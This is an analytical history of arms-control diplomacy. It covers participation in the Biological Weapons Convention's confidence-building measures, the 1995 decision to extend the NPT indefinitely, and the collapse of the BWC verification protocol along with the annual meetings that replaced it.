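| E | Laws, regulations and other measures | Since 1991 |
| F | Past offensive and defensive research programmes | Since 1991 |
| G | Vaccine production plants | Since 1991 |

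Forms A and G cover places with the people and equipment that a weapons programme could use. A government would use form B to report an outbreak like the one in Sverdlovsk. In form F, governments account for their own history since 1946, which can be the most embarrassing part of the return.

The 1991 conference made by far the largest changes. In 2011 the parties simplified some of the forms and removed form D, and they have changed nothing since. Form G still covers only human vaccines, although the Convention covers animal diseases and plants that make animal vaccines have similar equipment. Russia, among others, has proposed changes that the Working Group is still discussing. The understandings on Article I cover new techniques automatically, but the parties must agree to change the reporting forms before they cover a new kind of facility.

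### Who files the returns

Every party is supposed to file each year, even if it only ticks the boxes on the cover sheet. The 1986 wording is firm, stating that parties "are to implement" the measures, but it specifies no penalty for failing to do so. According to *BWC confidence building measures*, the CBMs are not a legal obligation, and parties still disagree about whether a "politically binding" measure obliges them to take part or only encourages them.

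The number of returns has grown slowly, with a long dip after 1996.

| Years | Returns in each successive year |
|---|---|
| 1987–1991 | 17, 21, 19, 29, 43 |
| 1992–1996 | 42, 39, 42, 51, 52 |
| 1997–2001 | 46, 41, 38, 40, 41 |
| 2002–2006 | 41, 35, 43, 52, 58 |
| 2007–2011 | 66, 63, 67, 71, 69 |
| 2012–2016 | 69, 65, 72, 73, 83 |
| 2017–2021 | 78, 80, 82, 85, 92 |
| 2022–2025 | 93 to 99, 106, 113, 108 by 12 September |

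The figures up to 2021 come from the BWC Implementation Support Unit. In *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (CBW Events, 2025), Guthrie reports that the number of returns has risen every year since 2017 and first passed 100 in 2023, so the 2022 total was in the nineties. The Implementation Support Unit had counted 108 returns by 12 September 2025 and expected the full-year total to beat the record of 113. Participation first reached half of the parties in 2021 and was about three in five in 2024.

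Appeals from review conferences seem to have had less effect than practical help. The conferences of 2006, 2011 and 2016 all declared an "urgent need" for more returns, but the annual total rose by only 17 between 2007 and 2016. Before 2006 the UN secretariat had no explicit authority to send reminders. The Implementation Support Unit now sends them three months before the deadline and helps governments that ask. Since 2022 it has run 55 training activities, according to the United Nations' *Measures on confidence-building and transparency* (2025), a transcript of a briefing by the unit's chief. The number of parties that had never filed fell from 62 in 2020 to 35 in August 2025. The training probably contributed, although the annual number of returns was already rising before it began, and the pandemic may also have drawn governments' attention to biological risks.

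Many governments have trouble collecting the information. The official who prepares the return may have no legal authority to demand data from a health ministry or a defence laboratory. In a survey of about 60 officials at a workshop in late 2024, 42% had worked on CBMs for only one or two years, and a third needed more than two weeks to prepare a return.

In 2012 and 2013 the parties agreed to work towards a step-by-step approach, in which a government can send the forms it has completed and add the rest later. They specified that an imperfect first return would have no negative consequences. This makes it easier for governments to start reporting, but the annual total of returns includes partial returns and blank declarations as well as full ones.

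### Who reads them

All parties may read every return, but the public may read one only if the government that filed it agrees. As of August 2025, independent researchers could not read 65% of that year's returns because governments had restricted access to parties.

For the first two decades, the UN secretariat bound the returns into a document that typically ran to more than 1,000 pages, in a mixture of six languages, and sent printed copies to diplomatic missions. Parties can now search the returns online, and since 2024 an electronic platform has offered optional translation.

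The returns are now easier to access, but they are still not widely read. In the 2024 workshop survey, 29% of officials said they never looked at another country's return, 30% hardly ever did, and only 7% read them regularly. The sample was small and not fully representative, but these officials were responsible for preparing their own countries' returns, so they were probably more interested than most.

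No central body analyses the returns. The parties have not authorised the Implementation Support Unit, which collects and counts them, to do so. The unit does not check whether a laboratory listed one year is missing the next, or whether a government's list matches what its scientists publish. Larger states can make these checks themselves, but a small foreign ministry usually cannot. In the survey, 77% of officials saw value in some form of collective discussion of the returns.

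### What the returns can show

*Confidence-Building Measures under the Biological Weapons Convention* (Feakes 2023) calls the CBMs the treaty's only formal transparency tool. Their defenders can point to regular reporting that did not exist in 1986. By August 2025, 63 parties had filed CBMs in each of the previous six years. A defence ministry that once treated all its biological research as secret may now have an official who describes it to other governments every spring.

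Compiling a return also helps the government that submits it. CBW Events notes that collecting the data lets a government check that it knows about all the relevant activities on its territory, and brings together ministries that rarely discuss the Convention. A government cannot regulate a dangerous laboratory it does not know about, so it benefits even if no foreign official reads the return.

Returns can also help other states ask better questions. Suppose a government lists three high-containment laboratories every year, and a scientific article then mentions a fourth. Another party can ask about the difference, first privately and then under Article V. Without the earlier returns, it would have no official statement to compare with the article. However, the omission might reflect a weapons programme, a new official or a ministry that ignored a request for data, and other parties can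 infer less from it when incomplete returns are common.

The Soviet case is the strongest evidence against relying on the CBMs. The Soviet Union joined the consensus that created them in 1986 and filed a return every year from 1987 while running the largest biological weapons programme in history. Much of the programme took place at Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. Western governments learned the programme's scale from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Leningrad institute, who defected to Britain in 1989.

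Russia, which continued the Soviet membership, is one of only nine states that filed every year from 1987 to 2021. Yet in 1992, after President Yeltsin had acknowledged the programme, Russia used the new form F to declare that offensive work had continued from 1946 until March of that year. Regular filing is therefore little evidence that a state is complying. Form F gave Russia a way to put the admission on record, but it took a change of government for Russia to make it.

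In fair defence of the CBMs, the parties never designed them to catch cheats. Feakes's unit accepts this, and its chief told delegates in 2025 that CBMs are no substitute for verification and cannot be used to assess compliance. But this also limits how far they can ease suspicion. A return can reassure governments that already have some reason to trust the state that submitted it. When governments lack that trust, as with the Soviet Union in the 1980s or the United States and Russia today, they need a way to check the return, and the BWC gives them none.

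## The 1995 decision to extend the NPT without limit

The BWC has no expiry date, so its parties never had to decide whether to extend it. The NPT's initial 25-year term ended in 1995, and that May its parties made the treaty permanent as part of a package that also included a stronger review process, a list of disarmament goals and a resolution on the Middle East.

Article X.2 required a conference to choose between keeping the treaty in force indefinitely and extending it "for an additional fixed period or periods". The decision needed a majority of all the parties, which meant 90 of the 178 at the time, and the nuclear-weapon states had no veto. It would bind every party without new ratifications, because governments had accepted Article X.2 when they joined. The decision therefore had a firmer legal basis than the statements that review conferences usually adopt.

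### Why the treaty had a time limit

Onderco, in *Networked Nonproliferation* (2021), traces the treaty's original time limit to European governments, chiefly American allies. Neither the first US draft, in 1965, nor the Soviet draft of 1967 set an end date. American officials expected the promise of a review conference to satisfy states that disliked a permanent commitment, but it did not. West Germany feared that the treaty would stop its industry from keeping up with modern technology. Switzerland argued that nuclear science was changing too fast and too unpredictably for an unlimited commitment. The same argument could support expiry clauses in AI agreements.

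Italy proposed a renewable term, after which any party could leave on six months' notice. The Soviet Union rejected such an easy exit, and the final joint draft set a term of 25 years, about as long as the nuclear age had lasted by then. West Germany would have preferred five to ten years.

By 1995 the European allies supported extending the treaty permanently, partly because American security guarantees had reassured them. Most of the remaining doubters belonged to the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mainly developing countries, and their main concern was disarmament. Malaysia's delegate calculated that the two largest arsenals together held 40,000 warheads, compared with 38,700 in 1970, and that the other three had grown from 400 to almost 1,200.

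### The options

Article X.2 allowed several kinds of extension. Peter Goosen, the South African diplomat responsible for nuclear matters, listed five for his government shortly before the conference. His colleague du Preez describes them in *South Africa and the 1995 NPT Review Conference* (2026).

| Extension | What would happen later | Attraction |
|---|---|---|
| Indefinite | The treaty would have no further expiry date | A permanent barrier to new nuclear-armed states |
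| One fixed period | The treaty would end with the period | A final deadline for disarmament |
| Successive periods, renewed automatically | A new period would begin unless a majority voted against it | A regular judgement, with little risk of losing the treaty |
| Successive periods, renewed by vote | The treaty would end unless a majority voted to continue | Stronger pressure on the nuclear-weapon states |
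| Conditional periods | Each review conference would set conditions, such as progress on disarmament, and check them | A direct link between disarmament and renewal |

Governments submitted three formal proposals by the 5 May deadline, according to the United Nations' *Final Document* (1995). Canada proposed a plain indefinite extension on behalf of 103 states, including every nuclear-weapon state except China, and eight more states signed later. Mexico proposed indefinite extension with disarmament measures. Indonesia and ten others, among them Iran, Malaysia, Nigeria and North Korea, proposed rolling 25-year terms, with a conference at the end of each. Three more African states then joined them.

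Supporters of permanence wanted a lasting legal barrier to new nuclear-armed states. Their case grew stronger after inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret nuclear programme and North Korea threatened to leave the treaty. Supporters of rolling terms also wanted the treaty to survive. According to the United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the 17th Meeting* (1995), Malaysia's delegate argued that 25-year terms would in effect continue the treaty indefinitely, while giving parties a legal basis for judging the nuclear-weapon states' record. Nigeria warned that permanence without a disarmament timetable would remove the urgency from negotiations.

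Egypt objected that the extension would bind Arab states permanently while their neighbour Israel, which had not joined the treaty, could keep its nuclear facilities uninspected.

### How the majority formed

The United States lobbied for about a year and a half to make the treaty permanent. Canada focused on 74 undecided countries, lobbying them through lunches, private meetings and repeated approaches in their capitals. Christopher Westdal, Canada's disarmament ambassador, described the campaign in an interview for *Delegate Perspectives on the 1995 NPT Review and Extension Conference* (Welsh 1995). In January, 16 states publicly supported indefinite extension. By the end of the conference's first week there were 30, and a week later 60 had signed Canada's draft. Westdal had expected the remaining states to see less point in holding out once a majority was visible.

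The non-aligned states might have slowed this campaign with a joint proposal. Their ministers met in Bandung, Indonesia, during the second week of the conference but could not agree on one. Only a few more states signed Canada's draft on 1 and 2 May, but 10 to 13 signed each day for the rest of that week.

Several delegates complained of pressure. Indonesia's ambassador, Nugroho Wisnumurti, told Welsh that small countries, including some Western ones, had protested to him about arm-twisting. Adolfo Taylhardat, who had devised an early version of the 25-year proposal, resigned as head of Venezuela's delegation when his government decided to sponsor Canada's draft. He said that a powerful state only had to remind a poor one of the help it gave. Westdal denied that threats or bribes had decided the matter, since they would often have backfired. Mexico's ambassador, Miguel Marín Bosch, knew of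 no link between the extension and US financial aid to his country, but said the American envoy had insinuated that permanence would help nuclear cooperation. These witnesses all had a stake in the result, and none could show how many governments had changed position because of pressure.

### South Africa's proposal

South Africa had dismantled a small nuclear arsenal and joined the NPT in 1991, so it had unusual authority with both camps. It did not at first favour a permanent extension, and in February 1995 a foreign ministry memorandum recommended extending the treaty for successive periods, perhaps of 15 years, each requiring a positive vote.

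Deputy President Thabo Mbeki changed South Africa's position at a meeting in Pretoria on 1 and 2 April. The foreign minister, Alfred Nzo, wanted a limited extension, and his adviser wanted a single fixed period, but Mbeki considered the treaty too important to risk. Du Preez, who attended, recalls that Mbeki proposed supporting indefinite extension on the basis of a set of principles with moral weight. Goosen and du Preez prepared the principles overnight.

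Goosen told Welsh that the principles had to be political commitments. If the parties attached legal conditions to the extension, the treaty could end when someone failed to meet them. New legal obligations would require an amendment, which was very difficult to achieve. South Africa could have sought a stronger text by majority vote, but Goosen thought only a consensus would commit everyone.

Nzo presented the plan to the conference on 19 April. Delegates negotiated 11 versions of the principles, counting the South African original, and reached agreement on 3 May.

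Accounts differ on how much the United States influenced Mbeki. Onderco dates real cooperation between the United States and South Africa from Mbeki's meeting with the US vice president, Al Gore, in late February. He argues that Mbeki's change of position helped split the non-aligned opposition. Du Preez found no evidence that American pressure changed Mbeki's mind, but he reports that letters from President Clinton and General Colin Powell prompted the Pretoria meeting. American diplomacy therefore at least brought the question to Mbeki, who overruled his foreign minister.

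### The package

The conference president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, turned South Africa's idea into a package. He feared that a divisive vote would damage the treaty, as he explains in *Multilateral Diplomacy and the NPT* (UNIDIR, 2023). He met uncommitted delegations one by one and found that most parties favoured permanence but also wanted further commitments to disarmament. He then led negotiations among about 25 delegations, including the coordinators of the political groups, who reported back to their members.

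These talks produced three decisions. Decision 1 confirmed the five-year schedule and established three annual preparatory meetings, where delegates would discuss substance as well as procedure. It also called for conferences to look forward as well as back. Taylhardat recalled that the nuclear-weapon states rejected the word "monitor" when someone proposed that conferences monitor progress towards the treaty's goals.

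Decision 2 listed principles and objectives in 20 paragraphs. It set only one firm date for disarmament, calling for negotiators to complete a nuclear test ban no later than 1996. It also called for talks to begin immediately on ending the production of fissile material, the plutonium and highly enriched uranium used in bombs. The nuclear-weapon states were to pursue "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce their arsenals. Malaysia and others had sought deadlines for more of these goals but did not get them.

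The nuclear-weapon states conceded little even when they agreed to the 1996 test-ban date. Marín Bosch said that four of them had been comfortable with that date since the previous year, so perhaps only France had made a concession.

Decision 3 made the treaty permanent. Indonesia's foreign minister, Ali Alatas, had pressed for clearer links within the package, so the preamble to Decision 3 emphasises the other two. Iran's delegate called the result a "conditional indefinite extension". That fairly describes the political bargain, but the operative sentence contains no condition. Dhanapala likewise treats the extension as legally binding and the other decisions as politically binding. A broken promise on disarmament would therefore give parties a grievance but would not end the treaty.

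The last element was a resolution on the Middle East. Egypt wanted it to name Israel as the country that had to join the treaty. Egypt's Mohamed Shaker told Welsh that the United States would accept this only if the text also named Djibouti, Oman and the United Arab Emirates. Those three had not joined either, but they had no nuclear facilities and did not want to be named.

After the negotiators removed the names, Arab states could not agree on the weaker text and declined to sponsor it, so they asked the United States, Russia and Britain to do so as the treaty's depositaries. Shaker hoped that sponsoring the resolution would make the three responsible for pursuing it. The resolution called on every state in the region to join the NPT and to take practical steps towards a zone free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. But it set no deadline and named no body to organise talks, and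 the parties were still arguing over how to carry it out when their 2015 conference failed.

### Why nobody called a vote

On 11 May Dhanapala told the conference that indefinite extension clearly had majority support and asked whether anyone objected to adopting the three decisions without a vote. Nobody objected, and the decisions were adopted. The conference then waived its 24-hour notice rule and adopted the Middle East resolution too.

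Several governments objected immediately afterwards. Malaysia said that the extension lacked consensus and that a secret ballot would have produced a different result. Egypt, Nigeria and Syria also said they did not support the extension. Such statements can weaken a conference's interpretation of a treaty, but they did not affect the extension because Article X.2 required only a majority.

The decision rule had already shaped the bargaining. At an ordinary review conference, an opponent can block agreement and the treaty continues as before. In 1995 opponents of permanence could not stop a majority, and the parties could not postpone the choice indefinitely because the treaty's first term had ended. But the opponents could still insist on a vote, and the majority was willing to make concessions to avoid one. Wisnumurti estimated that perhaps 38 states would have abstained or voted against.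 The extension would still have passed, but both sides thought an open division would weaken the treaty.

The majority also had reason to worry about a secret ballot. Canada's draft had 111 sponsors, 21 more than it needed. If 22 of them had not voted for it in a secret ballot, it would have needed votes from states that had not sponsored it. Some of those states did support permanence, including South Africa, which had stayed off the list to protect its role as mediator. But du Preez recalls non-aligned delegates who had signed on as sponsors without instructions from their capitals. He also cites a survey of conference statements by two advocacy groups, which counted between 63 and 73 states in favour of unconditional indefinite extension and about 92 that were undecided or preferred something else. An open vote by early May would almost certainly have succeeded, but a secret one was less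 predictable.

The parties never agreed on which kind of ballot to use, and the secretariat prepared for both. According to UNIDIR, a further complication was that many sponsors of Canada's proposal also found Mexico's draft attractive, and the rules required a simultaneous vote on all the proposals.

Dhanapala's wording let opponents accept the result by acknowledging only that a majority existed, without endorsing its choice. Taylhardat found this illogical, since a conference can turn a majority into a consensus but hardly needs a consensus to establish a majority. But the wording worked politically. Nigeria accepted that it could not stand in the majority's way, and Jordan deferred to the majority while maintaining that rolling terms were better.

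Scholars disagree about how much American power explains the outcome. *A subtle call to greatness* argues that the end of the Cold War allowed the United States to entrench a regime that many considered unjust. Onderco argues that Washington could never have coerced every opponent and instead succeeded through close ties to other well-connected states, namely the Europeans, South Africa and Egypt. The negotiations over the Middle East fit his account better, because the United States would have had little reason to bargain with Egypt if pressure alone had been enough. Still, the concessions were modest for a decision that opponents could never reverse by majority vote.

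The same delegates failed to agree on a review of the treaty's previous five years. The review required consensus, and they could leave without reaching it. The conference ended in the early hours of 13 May, according to *Multilateral diplomacy at the 1995 NPT review and extension conference* (Leigh-Phippard, 2023). Dhanapala mainly blamed a lack of time and the delegates' preoccupation with the extension. Delegations had also moved their most senior diplomats from the disarmament committee to his consultations. Wisnumurti blamed the usual confrontation over disarmament. The contrast with the extension suggests that the majority rule and the deadline helped delegates reach that decision, though exhaustion makes the comparison imperfect.

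### Did non-nuclear states give up their leverage?

Critics argued that extending the treaty permanently removed the only occasion when the nuclear-weapon states had to ask for something. Taylhardat said the effort governments had put into the conference showed that extension conferences mattered, and he regretted that there would be no more. Marín Bosch predicted that the new annual meetings would peter out unless 30 to 50 countries kept working at them.

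Events in the months around the conference partly support this complaint. Before it, the United States dropped its demand for a right to leave the test ban after ten years, partly with the extension in mind. Britain and France gave up their claim to conduct tests in exceptional circumstances. The five nuclear-weapon states also agreed on a Security Council resolution about security assurances, which the Council adopted six days before the conference opened.

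On 15 May, four days after the extension, China tested a nuclear weapon. In June, France announced that it would resume testing, with up to eight explosions (Acronym Institute, *ACRONYM Report No.7*, 1995). Neither country broke a firm promise, because Decision 2 asked only for "utmost restraint" until the test ban was in force. Negotiators finished the test-ban treaty in 1996, but the nuclear-weapon states had more reason to please others before the extension than after it.

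The leverage had a serious weakness, because non-nuclear states could use it fully only by letting the treaty expire. The nuclear-weapon states would then have kept their arsenals, and the non-nuclear states' neighbours would have been free to build their own. South Africa rejected fixed terms for this reason, having concluded that the NPT protected it better than its own bombs had. By Malaysia's figures, the arsenals were also larger in 1995 than in 1970, which suggests that a distant expiry date does little to bring about disarmament. The useful concessions came mostly in the last few years, when the deadline was close.

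The argument that fixed terms would have put the treaty at risk is stronger for some kinds of term than for others. With a single fixed period, the treaty would have expired at the end. With 25-year terms, the first renewal would have been due in 2020, when relations among the nuclear-weapon states were poor. If renewal had required a vote, 96 of today's 191 parties would have had to support it. If renewal had been automatic, 96 would have had to vote to end the treaty, which is hard to imagine. Malaysia's claim that rolling terms would in effect have been indefinite fits automatic renewal, where the argument about risk is much weaker.

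Automatic renewal would have carried a weaker threat, but it might still have produced concessions. The holdouts in 1995 could not realistically have defeated the extension, yet they obtained a package because the majority wanted unity. Another extension conference could have created a similar opportunity. It would also have let governments demand concessions for their cooperation every 25 years, and some might have kept a weapons option open in case the treaty ended. The parties gave up a real but limited source of pressure. The best alternative to permanence was less dangerous than its critics suggested.

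Article X.1 still allows an individual party to withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. Dhanapala warned that dissatisfied parties might withdraw if promises were not kept. A state that withdrew would lose many of the benefits it wanted to protect, as it would have by refusing to renew the treaty.

Defenders of permanence quoted in the PIR Center's *Experts on the NPT Indefinite Extension* also argue that it allowed parties to agree on the disarmament steps of 2000 and the action plan of 2010. That is plausible, but the promise of regular accountability might have produced similar texts if the treaty had been extended for rolling terms instead.

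In 1995 China's delegate insisted that the extension did not entitle the five nuclear-weapon states to keep their weapons for ever. Rauf (2026) reports in *The Bomb Wins Again* that the president's late drafts at the 2026 conference no longer contained a sentence to that effect. The conference also rejected a proposal by the Netherlands and others to hold two preparatory meetings instead of three, a change Rauf considers contrary to Decision 1. Non-nuclear states can protect the meeting schedule by refusing to change it, but they cannot secure disarmament that way.

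## The lost BWC protocol and the meetings that replaced it, 1991 to 2021

While NPT parties were deciding how long their treaty should last, BWC parties were trying to add inspections to theirs through a protocol, a separate treaty that would bind only the states that ratified it. The United States rejected the draft in 2001. For the next two decades, governments held annual meetings instead, but they could decide very little at them.

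### What the experts found

According to the Acronym Institute, the discovery that some parties had run secret weapons programmes persuaded governments that the Convention needed strengthening. But the United States doubted that anyone could verify compliance, so the 1991 review conference first asked a group of government experts, nicknamed VEREX, to examine possible verification measures "from a scientific and technical standpoint".

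VEREX's *Report* (1993) covers 21 measures. Twelve would be carried out from a distance, such as declarations, satellite images and surveys of scientific publications. The other nine would take place on site and include interviews, audits, sampling and medical examinations. The experts assessed what information each measure would provide, what it would cost, whether it could distinguish prohibited from permitted work, and whether it would expose commercial secrets.

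They agreed that no single measure could show whether a state was complying, but that some combinations would work better. For example, a satellite image can show a plant that a government left out of its declaration but not whether the plant makes vaccines or weapons, so inspectors could then ask to see inside.

The Netherlands and Canada also described their joint trial inspection of a large vaccine facility, and Britain described its trial inspection of a pharmaceutical pilot plant. All three governments found that the access given had not compromised commercial confidentiality. Two trials with cooperative hosts are weak evidence of how an inspection of an unwilling host would go, but they do count against the claim that inspectors inevitably expose trade secrets.

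A majority of the parties then asked for a special conference, which met in September 1994 and created a negotiating body called the Ad Hoc Group. Its mandate was to consider measures, "including possible verification measures", and to draft proposals for inclusion, "as appropriate, in a legally binding instrument" (reproduced in Dando and Whitby, 2025). The words "possible" and "as appropriate" made it easier for doubtful governments to agree. Many delegations hoped to have a draft by 1996, according to the BWC Special Conference's *Non-Paper of the Chairman of the Committee of the Whole* (1994), but the negotiations lasted until August 2001.

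### The draft protocol

By early 2001 the negotiators were working from a 343-page text with the disputed wording in brackets. On 30 March the chair, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, offered a compromise of about 210 pages, which Rissanen (2001) calls the "composite text" in *Hurdles Cleared, Obstacles Remaining*.

Under this draft, governments would declare biodefence programmes, high-security laboratories, vaccine plants and certain other facilities. Unlike the CBMs, the declarations would be legally binding, and a new organisation would check them. According to the Arms Control Association, its technical secretariat would collect the declarations and carry out visits and investigations, and its executive council could take especially grave and urgent cases to the UN General Assembly or Security Council.

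Inspectors would make "transparency visits" to declared facilities chosen at random. Parties could also raise doubts about a particular site. If a government did not declare a plant that appeared to meet the criteria, for example, another party could ask about it and consult that government. If the answers did not settle the matter, inspectors could make a clarification visit, even if the government had not offered one. A party that suspected an actual breach could ask for an investigation of a facility, or of a suspicious outbreak of disease.

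Governments still disagreed about how far these powers should go. According to the Arms Control Association's *Tóth Issues Draft BWC Protocol, Reactions in Geneva Mixed*, Western states wanted compulsory clarification visits that could extend to undeclared sites, while others opposed both ideas. Delegations also disagreed about how to distribute the random visits among countries.

### Why the United States said no

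On 25 July, the third day of the group's last scheduled session, the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, said that his government could not support the draft "even with changes". His speech, published as *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), rests mainly on a comparison with chemical weapons.

The ingredients of chemical weapons also have civilian uses, but for economic reasons they are made in only a modest number of recognisable plants. The Chemical Weapons Convention can therefore require governments to declare all of them, and an undeclared plant is suspicious in itself. Mahley argued that biology is different because almost any sizeable biological facility could be diverted to weapons work. He estimated that the United States alone had thousands, if not tens of thousands, of relevant sites, and said they changed often.

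Governments would therefore declare an almost random selection of the relevant facilities, and inspectors would visit a random sample of that selection. If a country had 10,000 such facilities and declared 500, and inspectors visited five a year, any one facility would have a one-in-2,000 chance of a visit each year, assuming both selections were truly random. Most visits would also be in countries with large biotechnology industries, and Mahley considered those countries the least likely to build biological weapons.

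He thought this small benefit came with serious risks. Inspectors might learn trade secrets from something as ordinary as the layout of a production line, and a company that used its right to conceal information might attract suspicion. The United States also had the largest declared biodefence programme and did not want to reveal its details. In September 2001 American journalists reported that the programme included secret projects, one of which had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomblet. American officials considered this work defensive, but other governments might well have disagreed if they had seen it in a declaration.

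Some delegations wanted the protocol to end separate export controls, such as those of the Australia Group, an informal group of states that coordinate their exports of sensitive biological and chemical goods. Mahley also objected to this, saying that the BWC was a disarmament treaty, not a trade treaty. He added that parts of the text would prevent the US Senate from approving the protocol.

### How supporters answered

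Pearson, Dando and Sims, in *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference*, count more than 50 of the roughly 55 negotiating states as willing to finish the protocol on the basis of Tóth's text. That count may overstate the real support, because some participants suspected others of endorsing the text to score "cheap points" while expecting Washington to reject it (Rissanen 2001, *A Turning Point to Nowhere?*).

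Brazil answered that no treaty could be foolproof. Australia thought that the protocol would make cheating harder and that its text already protected confidential information. In Washington, James Leonard, who had led the American delegation that negotiated the BWC, told a House hearing two weeks before the rejection that completing the protocol would serve US security despite its clear imperfections. His view appears in the introduction to Mahley's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2001).

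The two sides disagreed about the purpose of verification. Mahley asked whether inspectors would find a hidden programme, while the protocol's supporters wanted to make a government less confident that it could hide one. They argued that a cheating state would have to leave a site out of its declaration or disguise what happened there, and that either choice could lead to questions and a visit. Mahley replied that the state could do the work in a facility it did not have to declare.

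Mahley was probably right that random visits would seldom catch a determined cheat. His argument is weaker against investigations, because a government can direct them at a suspicious site using intelligence or a defector's account. He thought it important to be able to investigate disease outbreaks, and complained that other delegations wanted to restrict this power. A narrower protocol built around investigations might have met more of his objections, though states that feared politically motivated accusations would have resisted it.

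The other governments might not have reached agreement even if the United States had stayed. Australia said that there were serious differences among them and that some governments had never shown much urgency. Iran had long been reluctant to use Tóth's text and only that week said it was ready to discuss it.

The other states could have adopted a protocol without the United States, since it would have bound only those that joined. They decided against it because the United States had the largest biotechnology industry. They also expected Russia and China to stay out if the United States did, leaving mainly the protocol's supporters to inspect one another. The session ended on 18 August without an agreed report, because some delegations insisted on recording that the United States was to blame.

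### The conference that stopped for a year

The fifth review conference, described in *Left in Limbo* (Rissanen 2002), opened in November 2001, soon after the 11 September attacks and the anthrax letters in the United States. John Bolton, the US under secretary of state for arms control, began by accusing Iraq, Iran, North Korea, Libya, Syria, and Sudan of pursuing biological weapons. In place of the protocol, he proposed criminal laws, tighter control of dangerous pathogens, codes of conduct for scientists, and international investigations that the UN Secretary-General could start.

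Most delegations wanted to keep the Ad Hoc Group's mandate alive but knew that Washington would not resume negotiations, so they tried to avoid the subject, which one diplomat called a "Sleeping Beauty". Less than two hours before the scheduled close on the last day, the American delegation offered to accept annual meetings if the conference terminated the mandate.

The proposal infuriated even close allies, and EU delegates boycotted a meeting of the Western Group. According to the Arms Control Association, Bolton said the last day is "when you negotiate" and that his government had signalled its position for weeks. An official in Geneva replied that the United States had never before said publicly that it wanted to end the mandate. The parties suspended the conference for a year to avoid outright failure.

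Tóth, who was also the conference president, said the final declaration was "95% ready", but he hoped to revive it and so had reason to sound optimistic. Nine issues, including compliance and export controls, had still been open that morning, so the conference might have failed even without the American proposal.

In September 2002 the United States suggested ending the resumed session within a day, with a single decision to meet again in 2006. Its allies objected, and Tóth drafted a decision that provided for annual meetings until then. Chevrier (2002), in *Waiting for Godot or Saving The Show?*, reports that Washington would not allow even a comma to change. The parties accepted Tóth's text on 14 November, mainly because nobody wanted the blame for another failure.

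They abandoned the draft declaration, including passages on disease surveillance that they had already agreed on. A proposal on CBMs also failed, despite broad support. But the mandate remained in force, because ending it would also have required consensus.

### Meetings without the power to decide

Under the 2002 decision, recorded in the UN final document, the annual meetings were to "discuss, and promote common understanding and effective action" on five topics. Experts would write factual reports, the parties would reach any conclusions by consensus, and the 2006 review conference would decide whether to do anything more. Chevrier notes that all five topics came from Bolton's 2001 proposals.

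Later conferences changed the topics but kept most of this design. Diplomats call each series of meetings an intersessional programme.

| Programme | Main topics | Meetings each year |
|---|---|---|
| 2003–2005 | National laws and pathogen security (2003); responses to alleged use, and disease surveillance (2004); codes of conduct for scientists (2005) | Two weeks for experts, one for the parties |
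| 2007–2010 | National implementation (2007); biosafety, biosecurity and education (2008); help with disease surveillance (2009); assistance after alleged use (2010) | One week for experts, one for the parties |
| 2012–2015 | Every year: peaceful cooperation, new science and national implementation. Also CBMs (2012–13) and assistance under Article VII (2014–15) | One week for experts, one for the parties |
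| 2018–2020 | Every year: cooperation, new science, national implementation, assistance, and strengthening the Convention's institutions | Eight days for experts, four for the parties |

In the first two programmes, most topics were discussed for only one year. The 2011 conference therefore made three of them permanent, so that delegates could follow them from year to year. Some governments also wanted to let the annual meetings make decisions, but the conference kept that power for itself. A proposal that won wide support in 2012 would have to wait for the next review conference in 2016, where a single party could still block it.

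The non-aligned states had accepted the first programme on the understanding that it would last for an "extremely limited" time. They also warned that the parties would eventually have to deal with regulation, compliance and cooperation together. But the parties kept the format until 2021 and left verification off the agenda of all four programmes.

### A small office and a shortage of money

A commentary in Disarmament Diplomacy on the 2002 decision blamed the Convention's troubles on a "chronic institutional deficit". The 2006 conference partly corrected this by creating the Implementation Support Unit, which had three staff in the UN's disarmament office in Geneva. By comparison, the organisation that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention employs about 500 people. The 2011 conference gave the unit more work, including a database to match requests for assistance with offers, but no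 more staff.

The 2016 conference nearly ended the programmes. The parties adopted a final declaration and renewed the unit's mandate, but they could not agree on topics or expert meetings for the next five years. By most accounts, Iran blocked a fuller programme because it wanted negotiations on a binding protocol to resume. The BWC *Report of the Meeting of States Parties* (2017) quotes the minimal decision, which was to meet annually, for up to five days in 2017, and seek consensus on what to do before the next review conference.

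That instruction allowed the 2017 meeting to approve a programme itself, which an annual meeting could not ordinarily do. Russia, Britain and the United States, the Convention's depositaries, drafted a joint proposal despite their poor relations. That December, the parties agreed on a programme for 2018–2020.

By then the Convention was running out of money. The parties pay for the meetings and the unit themselves, and several were behind with their contributions. UN rules do not let officials spend money that has not arrived, so the arrears threatened the meetings and the staff's contracts. In 2018 the parties set up a reserve fund from donations, which made the finances more stable but did not oblige anyone to pay on time.

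The parties discussed a great deal under the new programme, but in 2018 and 2019 they could not agree on any conclusions from the experts' work. The COVID-19 pandemic then delayed the 2020 meetings until 2021, so the parties held no formal meetings in the pandemic's first year.

### What the meetings changed

The meetings helped most when governments could act on an idea at home without waiting for others. In 2003 officials compared criminal laws and rules for handling pathogens, and states with experience began to help others draft legislation. From 2006 the European Union paid for some of this legal help. Some of the credit belongs to the UN Security Council, which in April 2004 adopted Resolution 1540. It legally obliges every state to have laws that keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists and other private actors. The BWC meetings mainly offered advice on how to meet that obligation.

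The clearest result on laboratory practice came in 2008, when the parties recorded a common understanding of biosafety and biosecurity. Biosafety means preventing accidental releases and exposure, while biosecurity means preventing theft, misuse and deliberate release. The distinction matters in negotiations because French and Spanish traditionally use one word for both. It also matters in a laboratory, where good ventilation protects staff from an accident but does not stop an employee from stealing a culture. The parties did not turn the definitions into a standard that laboratories had to meet.

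The parties repeatedly discussed codes of conduct for scientists but never adopted one. Their discussions did encourage work outside the treaty. In 2005 an international network of science academies issued principles for such codes, and in 2021 Chinese, American and other scientists published a fuller set, the Tianjin guidelines.

They made far less progress on proposals that needed a joint decision. Britain suggested an annual scientific advisory panel in 2001, and the parties still had none 20 years later. Non-aligned states asked for a committee on peaceful cooperation in 2001 and were still asking for one in 2021. The parties discussed assistance under Article VII for years without agreeing on a procedure for requesting it, even though a government under biological attack would need one immediately.

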